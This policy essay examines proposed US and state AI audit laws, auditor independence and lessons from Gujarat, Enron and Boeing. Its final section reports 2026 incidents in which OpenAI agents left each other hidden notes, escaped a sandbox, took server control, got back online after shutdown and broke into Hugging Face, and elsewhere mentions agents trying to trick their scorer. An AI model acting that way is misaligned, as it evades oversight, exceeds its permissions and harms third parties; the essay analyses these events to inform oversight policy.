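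IVOs would apply a loose standard. They would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a filter cuts a model's chance of causing $100 billion in damage from 1% to 0.1%. The expected damage falls from $1 billion to $100 million. But if the developer can show $5 billion in expected benefits, the model passes with or without the filter.

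On this reading of the test, IVOs would judge whether releasing a model is better than having no model, when the useful question is usually whether a safeguard is worth its cost. They would also have to estimate the model's value to medicine or business, which takes very different skills from testing for weapons risks. The Under Secretary could tighten the test somewhat by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

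### What would the auditor see?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to give its IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. This clearly covers Tarn's test logs and the people who kept them. An IVO could also subcontract work to specialists, so an accounting firm could check the records while an evaluation firm tested the model. The IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

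The wording probably also covers weights and versions without safeguards, but the bill doesn't mention either, so a developer could argue that an auditor doesn't need them. The EU's implementing regulation for the AI Office avoids much of this argument by explicitly naming the weights.

A developer that withheld necessary access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. Tarn, with an annual turnover of €30 billion, takes in about €82 million a day, so it could refuse for three weeks at a cost of roughly 1% of its sales in that period. The US Attorney General could also ask a court to order access, and defying a court is much riskier. The IVO would have to describe any serious limits on its access in its report, so readers would at least know not to rely too heavily on a favourable conclusion.

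The annual compliance auditor would have similar access, but the developer could forbid her to take notes or keep copies. Her report would go to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a redacted version. The developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, but the Attorney General could see only the redacted report. An IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could dispute a draft but couldn't hold back the final version.

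The bill wouldn't give an IVO a continuous presence at the developer. The IVO would do "ongoing" assessment and monitoring, but it would get access "upon request", so it would have to know what to ask for. The bill gives it no right to a desk in the developer's offices, to attend meetings or to look around without asking. An IVO could negotiate for these rights in its contract, but the developer could refuse. The *Section-by-Section Summary*, published in July by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, could be taken to promise more than the bill does, because it describes access "at any time".

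Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Neither the roundup nor Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) mentions embedded evaluators among the changes. Leaving them out would be odd because self-improvement would happen inside the company, possibly months before a release, and an auditor who visited twice a year could miss most of it.

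The full text could still add embedded access. Trahan released a new summary on 19 November and promised that the text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, but the text hadn't appeared ten days later. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes by the end of November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

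### A missing safeguard, one week before release

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force as introduced, and Tarn has hired an IVO and plans to release a new model next Monday. This Monday, the IVO's lead auditor finds that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons doesn't run when customers reach the model through a cloud partner. Tarn's engineers need three weeks to fix it, but its managers want to launch on time and add the filter later.

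The IVO could describe the problem in an ordinary assessment report, which it must file at least every six months and can file more often if it thinks the risks justify it. If it had previously found Tarn's safeguards acceptable, it would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days of changing its mind. The table gives the latest date for each later step if the IVO files its report on the day it finds the problem.

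| Step | Ordinary report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Report reaches the Under Secretary and Tarn | day 0 | day 0 |
| Tarn tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | day 14 | day 7 |
| IVO gives its opinion on Tarn's plan | day 21 | day 14 |
| Tarn sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | day 30 | day 21 |
| Tarn publishes a summary and a redacted report | day 30 | not required |

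Tarn launches the model on day 7. With an ordinary report, Tarn could sell the model for a week before it had to answer the IVO. With a supplemental report, its answer would be due on launch day, though if the IVO took all seven days to write the report, the report itself might not arrive until then. None of these steps suspends the release. Only ordinary reports have to be published, so the quicker procedure is less useful to an auditor who wants publicity.

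If the IVO decides that the missing filter poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, in this case by Thursday. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, normally after giving Tarn a chance to fix the fault. The order would have to describe any repair that would end the danger. This route could plausibly work within the week.

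The provision for imminent catastrophic risks may also apply in more cases than its name suggests. The US House of Representatives' text defines such a risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the deaths needn't be expected soon. An auditor might still hesitate to involve the Secretary over a filter that fails for one group of customers, especially if she expected the Secretary to ban the whole model.

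The other legal route depends on whether Tarn promised the filter in its framework. The bill requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so launching without a promised filter would be a violation. The US Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day and an injunction, a court order that could keep the model off the market until the filter worked. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive developers' incident and risk reports could also sue, normally after notifying the federal government.

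The fines alone wouldn't change Tarn's decision. Three weeks at $1 million a day comes to $21 million, about 1% of the €2 billion that Tarn gained by launching three weeks early in the earlier example. An injunction would matter far more, but government lawyers would have to prepare the case and persuade a judge within a few days. They would probably also have to prove that the violation would cause irreparable harm, a usual condition for an injunction, because the bill waives that requirement only for emergency orders and not for violations of a developer's framework.

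They might not hear about the problem directly from the IVO either. An IVO may refer violations of section 5, which covers IVOs, to the attorneys general, but the duty to follow a framework is in section 4. So a federal lawyer would more likely learn about the missing filter from the IVO's report or from the Under Secretary. A state attorney general would get the report only if she had also signed up separately for IVO reports.

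If Tarn never promised the filter and the danger isn't imminent, Tarn can probably launch. It must tell the IVO what it intends to do, and "add the filter in three weeks" would be a complete answer. The IVO could reply that this is inadequate, and Tarn would have to pass that opinion to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check whether Tarn had added the filter, which would produce another report.

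The bill leaves the decision to Tarn, but Tarn might still decide to wait. It would have to publish its risk assessments by launch day, and knowingly giving a false impression of them would be a violation. If someone later misused the model, a written warning from the IVO would be very useful to anyone suing the company. An ethical or cautious manager could also use the report to persuade others at Tarn to wait.

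### Does an IVO have a remediation right?

A right to make developers fix faults needs a deadline for the fix and a consequence for missing it. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for writing about a fault, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing them, but no deadline for correcting the fault. Section 5 does not require developers to reach the "acceptable" level against which the IVO judges them.

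The text offers some support for a stronger reading. Section 5 mentions "corrective action obligations", which suggests that developers have some. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A regulator could cite both phrases to argue that developers must make important repairs.

The second phrase is probably about the IVOs themselves, because only they hold licences. Under another provision, an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it recommended the right repair and the developer failed to make it. The drafters evidently expected some developers to ignore recommendations, and they protected the IVO without adding a penalty for the developer. So an IVO would mainly have a right to report, along with a duty to call in the Secretary in an emergency.

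A false statement about a repair is easier to punish. If Tarn tells the Under Secretary that it has installed the filter and it hasn't, it can face a fine for misrepresentation. It might also face one for announcing a repair it never intended to make. The case is much weaker if Tarn sincerely plans the repair and then drops it for lack of time. The IVO would have to report within seven days of determining that Tarn's earlier statement was no longer accurate, but Tarn would again only be required to give a written answer.

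The Under Secretary might be able to create a remediation right without new legislation. The bill lets that official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could include a promise to carry out an IVO's most urgent recommendations before release. Since developers must comply with their frameworks, breaking that promise would expose them to daily fines and an injunction. A developer would probably challenge the rule as going beyond the bill, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". Congress could avoid the dispute by adding the requirement to section 4.

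A developer could make such a promise today, because California's SB 53 already binds the largest companies to their published frameworks. If Tarn wrote in its framework that it would delay any release until it had fixed the faults its auditor called critical, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million. Tarn could still drop the promise by rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. But having to explain the change in public makes the promise stronger than a pledge in a speech or blog post.

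### What the other laws, plans and pledges offer

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 leave audits optional, so an auditor gets access only if the developer agrees. The mandatory audits in the state's November report aren't yet in a bill, so the legislature would still have to decide what auditors may see and how quickly developers must fix problems.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026) to commit his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

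The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The table includes the bill for comparison, although the NSA would be acting as a regulator rather than an outside auditor.

| Arrangement | Access | Standard | Who gets the report | Remediation right | Sanction | Status |
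|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | records, staff and systems, as needed | developer's own framework | developer, then government and public | no, but government can sue over a broken framework | up to $1 million a day; injunction | introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | same, on request | benefits must outweigh catastrophic risks | Under Secretary and developer together | no, only a duty to reply | up to $1 million a day for refusing access or a reply; injunction | introduced July 2026 |
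| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | whatever the developer agrees to | adequacy of safety measures, for IVOs | depends on the engagement | none over a developer that hires nobody | none for declining an audit | signed 2026 |
| California's November report | for the legislature to decide | state baseline standards | state regulators, unredacted | for the legislature to decide | for the legislature to decide, apart from the proposed emergency shutdown | recommendation |
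| White House Accord | no legal right | no legal standard | no legal requirement | none in law | none in law | signed September 2026, voluntary |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | embedded evaluators | no legal standard | no legal requirement | none in law | none in law | pledged September 2026, voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | model, training, safety tests and release plans | serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | NSA does the review | yes, held by government | release generally has to wait | introduced November 2026 |

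The evaluators with the deepest access in the table have the weakest legal backing. An evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI might learn about a missing filter weeks before an IVO would. But if the company launched anyway, she could only object, make the problem public if her contract allowed it, or resign. A contract could require the company to delay the release, but that would do little good if her only remedy was to sue her own client for damages, because a court might award her very little when she had lost almost nothing herself.

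A voluntary arrangement can still work well while the company wants it to. Embedded evaluators would also gain experience that lawmakers could use to write better access rules. OpenAI also seems willing to accept some legal requirements. In September it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including outside assessment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate.

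States might also experiment with remediation rights. Trahan's July summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws that the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state duties targets. That version might have prevented a state from adding a repair deadline to its audit law. Under the November version, which Broadband Breakfast describes as sparing more protective state laws, a state could try a remediation right even if Congress didn't include one.

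### Who should be able to delay a release?

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. If Tarn had submitted its model under this bill, it would probably have had time to repair the filter before the review ended. If the filter still wasn't fixed by then, Tarn would normally have had to delay the launch. The NSA's power would be much closer to a remediation right than anything an IVO would have.

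Developers could release a model if the NSA missed its deadline, so a short-staffed agency would lose its power over the models it hadn't managed to examine. Without that rule, an understaffed agency could block a harmless model for months by doing nothing. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He may well be right about clearances, but his bill would still require the government to find enough testers of its own.

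Congress could instead give the IVO the power to delay a release, but there are good reasons not to. A mistaken finding would then cost a developer a great deal. American courts are also wary of laws that give a private body coercive power over other companies without supervision by a government agency. And if every serious finding delayed a release, auditors would come under much more pressure not to make one.

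A short automatic delay would avoid most of these problems. If an IVO reported a critical fault before a release, the developer would have to wait until it had fixed the fault or the Under Secretary had decided whether the release could go ahead. If the Under Secretary hadn't decided within, say, ten working days, the delay would end. In Tarn's case, if the IVO filed its report on the day it found the problem and the Under Secretary did nothing, the launch would move back by at most about a week. If the Under Secretary agreed with the IVO, Tarn would have to install the filter before launching.

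The auditor would do most of the technical work, and a public official would make the binding decision. But the Under Secretary would need someone on staff who could read the report within those ten days and judge whether the auditor was right.

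## Can auditors stay independent of the developers that pay them?

An auditor can probably stay independent of a company that pays for her work if somebody else chooses her, sets her fee and sometimes repeats her tests. The main American laws and bills on AI audits let the developer choose. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The proposed FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their compliance auditors and independent verification organizations.

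### How a client gains influence over its auditor

Suppose Tarn needs an auditor. Its managers talk to three firms and choose the one whose earlier reports caused the least trouble. They agree on a fee and on what the audit will cover. During the audit, they decide how quickly to answer requests, so a friendly auditor may get the logs in a day while a difficult one waits two weeks. With four months left on her contract, the auditor finds out that Tarn never ran its biology test. Tarn can decline to renew the contract without giving a reason, and other developers may read her report before they choose their own auditors.

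Nobody at Tarn has to threaten her, because she can work out the cost of a harsh report herself. In purely financial terms, she does better by telling the truth only if

b × L > d × V

Here b is the chance that someone exposes a report that was too lenient, and L is what her firm would then lose. V is the future profit she expects from Tarn, and d is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing that profit.

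Suppose, using invented figures, that Tarn is worth €10 million in future profit and that a harsh report makes losing Tarn as a client 50 percentage points more likely. Telling the truth then costs her firm €5 million on average. If exposure would cost the firm its licence, and with it €40 million in profit from four clients like Tarn, the chance of exposure, b, has to exceed 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%, for honesty to be more profitable. If Tarn is the only client, the firm has only €10 million to lose, so b has to exceed 50%. An auditor with one big client is therefore especially hard to keep honest.

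The formula measures how tempted an auditor is but doesn't predict what she will do, because many people tell the truth even when they lose by it. It also shows where a government could intervene. If officials assign auditors, d falls towards zero. Repeating some of the tests raises b, and requiring a licence that officials can take away raises L.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Researchers changed several of these things at once in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 industrial plants. (They ran the trial of extra inspections in Gujarat at the same time.)

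Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

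The researchers picked about half the plants at random for a reformed system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who was paid 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then did back-checks, unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings and find out whether the auditor had reported truthfully, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

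Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants that had stayed in the usual system. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

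Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but 59% of the back-checkers' readings were above it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the reforms still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checkers did, so some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. This suggests that the new incentives changed how the same firms behaved, and that the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

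Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

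Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, nobody knows how much each part contributed, but there are some hints. Auditors' readings in the reformed system jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at plants in the usual system too. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some back-checks.

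The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. An AI audit is also harder to reproduce than a measurement of dust from a chimney, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. But the result undermines the idea that licensing auditors and limiting their years of service is enough, because Gujarat already did both when auditors were falsifying 29% of readings.

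### Enron's auditor and the reforms that followed

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other work for Enron. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen, as had many of his colleagues. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's transactions. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron.

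That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and collapsed.

Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

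The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects samples of audits and can fine or ban audit firms. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that the auditor had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. Serious faults in audits are therefore still common two decades after the reforms. These percentages don't measure how many companies publish false accounts, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits and a company's accounts can be right even if its auditor didn't check them properly.

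The inspections probably still do some good. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. The auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

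Auditors have also cheated on the inspections. From 2015 to 2017, staff at KPMG, another large accounting firm, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. A former PCAOB employee brought some of this information when he joined KPMG, and others passed on more while they still worked at the board. KPMG used one list to re-review the audits before inspectors arrived. It later paid a $50 million penalty. An AI regulator that checks auditors' work will have the same problem if its few technical staff hope to work for the firms they check.

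### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Boeing's own employees did much of the safety checking on its aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet its safety rules. The FAA used to appoint the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they reported directly to the agency. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

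These employees helped to certify the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". A House committee reported in 2020 that several employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about this and did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

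Congress changed the arrangement in 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee, every employee has an adviser at the agency, and managers can face penalties for interfering with the employees' work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them. Managers could still affect the employees' pay and decide who would lose work first in a downturn.

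The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised will work inside the companies but should answer to someone outside. Whether they do will depend on details the pledges leave open, such as who pays the evaluators and who can remove them. An evaluator who is embedded at Tarn and hopes for a permanent job there could be in much the same position as Boeing's engineers.

### What AI evaluators need from developers

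METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that evaluators face "soft pressure" because they want developers "to continue to work with us", CalMatters reports. METR is a nonprofit and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access to new models. Developers decide who gets access before release, and an evaluator without it has little to evaluate.

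Evaluators also need a lot of computing power, and developers often give it to them. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators used them to have an OpenAI model read the agents' messages, so the company under investigation supplied the main tool. METR (2026) also disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its keys and used about $600,000 in credits, which a model developer had likewise provided free. A small nonprofit would struggle to replace gifts of this size.

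Developers can also influence which questions an investigator asks. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined the period the Hugging Face investigation would cover. MINT Research adds that the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen during training. The narrow scope may have been reasonable, since three people had only six days on OpenAI's premises. But readers learned much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI's training had taught them to do it, which is the more awkward question for OpenAI.

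Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has noticed a related problem with selling evaluations as a service. Developers have more reason to pay for help with faults that annoy their customers, which their own engineers are already good at finding, than for a search for faults that would embarrass them or delay a release. An evaluator that depends on developers for business may therefore drift towards useful work that poses little risk to them, even if its reports are all honest.

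Confidentiality terms can also limit auditors' independence. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. The post therefore asks readers not to call that work an audit. Terms have improved since. METR published its Hugging Face report with a statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. But the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing, tested a Google model this summer and gave the results only to Google. The secrecy did little harm in that case because AVERI's aim was to try out a method that hides the test questions from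 the developer and the model's weights from the tester.

People also move between auditors and developers. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, led two teams at OpenAI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked there. This is hard to avoid, because most people who know how frontier developers test their models learned it at one of them. Such people know where to look for problems, and some left because they were unhappy with what they saw. An evaluator who might want to go back is a greater worry, because the field is so small that she may have only half a dozen plausible future employers, including the developer she is auditing.

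### Do nonprofit status and reputation solve the problem?

Defenders of today's evaluators can fairly say that these organisations are very different from Gujarat's audit firms. A nonprofit has no shareholders who want higher fees, and many of its staff took the job because they worry about AI. Its reports are valuable only if people believe them, so one dishonest report could ruin it. AVERI goes further and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts free credits from six AI companies. The Hugging Face report also supports the defenders' case. It described OpenAI's agents trying for days to trick the system that scored them, which an investigator trying to please its host would be unlikely to report.

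These are good reasons to trust today's evaluators more than an ordinary contractor. But one critical report about an already public incident doesn't tell us much about what happens when only the evaluator and the developer know about a fault. Outsiders also can't count the investigations that developers didn't allow, or the requests that evaluators decided not to make.

Reputation is also a weak check on auditors when their mistakes rarely come to light. Suppose an auditor wrongly approves a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a visible disaster. The chance that nothing happens for ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the auditor would probably keep her undeserved good name for the whole decade. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but false reports were still common until someone started repeating the measurements.

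Andersen is even harder to reconcile with the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. It had built its reputation over almost ninety years, and Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue. In the formula above, L was far larger than V, so the firm had a strong incentive to tell the truth. But losing Enron could have ended the career of the partner in charge of the account, while most of the harm from a damaged reputation would fall on 85,000 other people. A small nonprofit might do better, because its leaders know about each report and bear more of the damage if it is wrong. However, losing one developer's cooperation would also hurt it much more.

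If Illinois and Congress create steady demand for audits by making them compulsory, commercial firms will enter the market, as they did in accounting. A rule that works only when auditors are unusually committed would then protect very little.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

California's expert panel recommended in November that the state consider choosing which auditor performs each evaluation. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. These proposals need new legislation, although SB 813 already requires a state agency to certify verification organizations by January 2028.

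Assignment is the most promising remedy, because it removes the developer's power to reward a lenient auditor with more work. It was part of the package that succeeded in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its auditor. One partial exception is England, where a body called Public Sector Audit Appointments chooses auditors for nearly all local councils and sets the scale of fees. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only about 1% of the audits for the previous financial year. Low fees and a shortage of qualified auditors were among the causes. So an official who assigns auditors must also make sure enough firms want the work.

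The shortage would be worse in AI. Suppose there are eight large developers and four qualified auditors. If two of the auditors have recently done paid work for one developer and a third employs several people who own its shares, an official who excludes every auditor with a conflict has only one left to assign to that developer. Choosing at random from all four would ignore these conflicts and might send a cybersecurity specialist to judge a biology test. Officials could instead draw lots among the auditors who are qualified for the job and have no serious conflict. A lottery would also make it harder for a governor who disliked a developer to send it a hostile auditor.

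amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, worries that a small group of approved assessors would end up deciding which companies can compete. It wants competition between assessors and the right to take valid evidence from one to another. It also admits that a developer might shop for an agreeable one. Competition would be more useful if auditors had to compete for the approval of whoever checks their accuracy, and not for the developer's business. More auditors would help under either arrangement.

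Auditors could be paid from a common fund. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. The cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for IVOs would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so if an annual audit cost $10 million, it would add up to 0.3% of that. The fund should also buy computing power at market prices, because an auditor paid from the fund but using Tarn's free credits would still depend on Tarn.

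California's panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the money going to CalCompute, a public computing project. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, it would add more to the cost of a thorough audit than a quick one. A levy based on a developer's revenue or computing power wouldn't penalise thoroughness.

### Making it harder to get rid of an auditor

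If developers keep the right to choose their auditors, a fixed term would stop them from dismissing one during a dispute. Tarn, for example, might have to keep its auditor for four years unless the regulator agreed there was good reason to end the contract. A term of several years would also give the auditor time to learn the developer's systems, which may take months. If the term can't be renewed, the auditor has no reason to please Tarn to win a second one. But she would still need another developer to hire her next, which is roughly why Gujarat's three-year limit achieved so little. With four auditors in the market, every developer would also have used all of them within 16 years, and probably much sooner if some had conflicts of interest.

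A ban on auditors doing other business with the developers they audit is easier to write. Andersen earned more from Enron for other work than for the audit, so even a fixed audit fee wouldn't have made it independent. The FRONTIER Act would bar compliance auditors from having a "financial interest" in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The US House text is unclear on whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest, and the fee rule wouldn't cover the promise of next year's audit. For independent verification organizations (IVOs), the bill leaves most of these questions to regulations and asks Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent the organizations are.

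The ban would matter most for large accounting firms, which Homewood and colleagues suggested could carry out simple compliance reviews. These firms have the staff and understand audit rules, but they also advise companies on using AI. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its 470,000 employees. It could still audit Anthropic's competitors, but they might not want a close partner of Anthropic reading their records.

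For nonprofits, the ban should cover gifts as well as contracts, because free credits, early access for research and invitations to joint projects can be worth more than a fee. Early access should still be allowed, since evaluators learn a lot from it and the public benefits. But developers should have to offer it to every licensed auditor on the same terms, so that they can't withdraw it from just one.

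Publication rights would make developers less willing to dismiss an auditor over a harsh report. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the old auditor. The old auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would take little of a regulator's time. If Tarn dropped its auditor a month after she asked about the biology test, the public would know that the two had argued about testing, even if the details stayed secret. The rule should override any confidentiality clause and also cover evaluators whose access a developer cuts off without formally dismissing them.

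### Should auditors be liable for bad audits?

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury resulting from an IVO's wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they would lose if the IVO had acted in line with its duties and the regulations. A company that lost a billion dollars in a cyberattack couldn't sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately lied in its report.

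There is a reasonable case for giving auditors some immunity. A small nonprofit can't pay for a disaster that kills thousands of people, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without any immunity, the most careful evaluators might not apply for a licence. But the bill protects careless auditors as much as careful ones. A compromise would be to make auditors liable for gross negligence up to a limit, such as ten times their annual fee. An auditor who charged $10 million a year could then lose at most $100 million, which insurers can cover. Insurers would also have a reason to check an auditor's work before covering it.

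With lawsuits mostly ruled out, an IVO's main reason to stay honest would be the risk of losing its licence. It could keep the licence after a failure if it had reported the fault and recommended a proper repair, so it would have a strong reason to write down what it finds, whatever its client wants. But it might also list every fault it can imagine, which would make the serious ones hard to pick out.

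Officials may hesitate to revoke a licence when there are only a few IVOs. After Andersen's collapse, four large accounting firms audited nearly all of the biggest American companies. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping rich clients evade taxes. Prosecutors agreed to a $456 million settlement instead of going to trial, reportedly in part because a conviction could have destroyed the firm and left only three. If Tarn's IVO were one of four, revoking its licence would mean the regulator had to find new auditors for all the IVO's clients. Smaller penalties, such as fines, a temporary ban on new clients or the removal of one lead auditor, would be easier to impose, so the threat of them would be more believable.

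## What did regulators and outside evaluators learn about the incidents of 2026?

Regulators and outside evaluators learned a good deal about the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, but only after others had found them. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public data through a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Nobody noticed for about two months, until OpenAI reviewed its own records. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

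### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first signs of trouble to May.

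| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | began leaving each other notes on an internal server during training | no known response |
| by 26 May | reached the internet | around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | took administrator control of the server | an alert led responders to the notes, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
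| 4–6 July | overloaded the server | took the server offline and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7–8 July | set up a new message board and got back online | had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | broke into Hugging Face | no known response |
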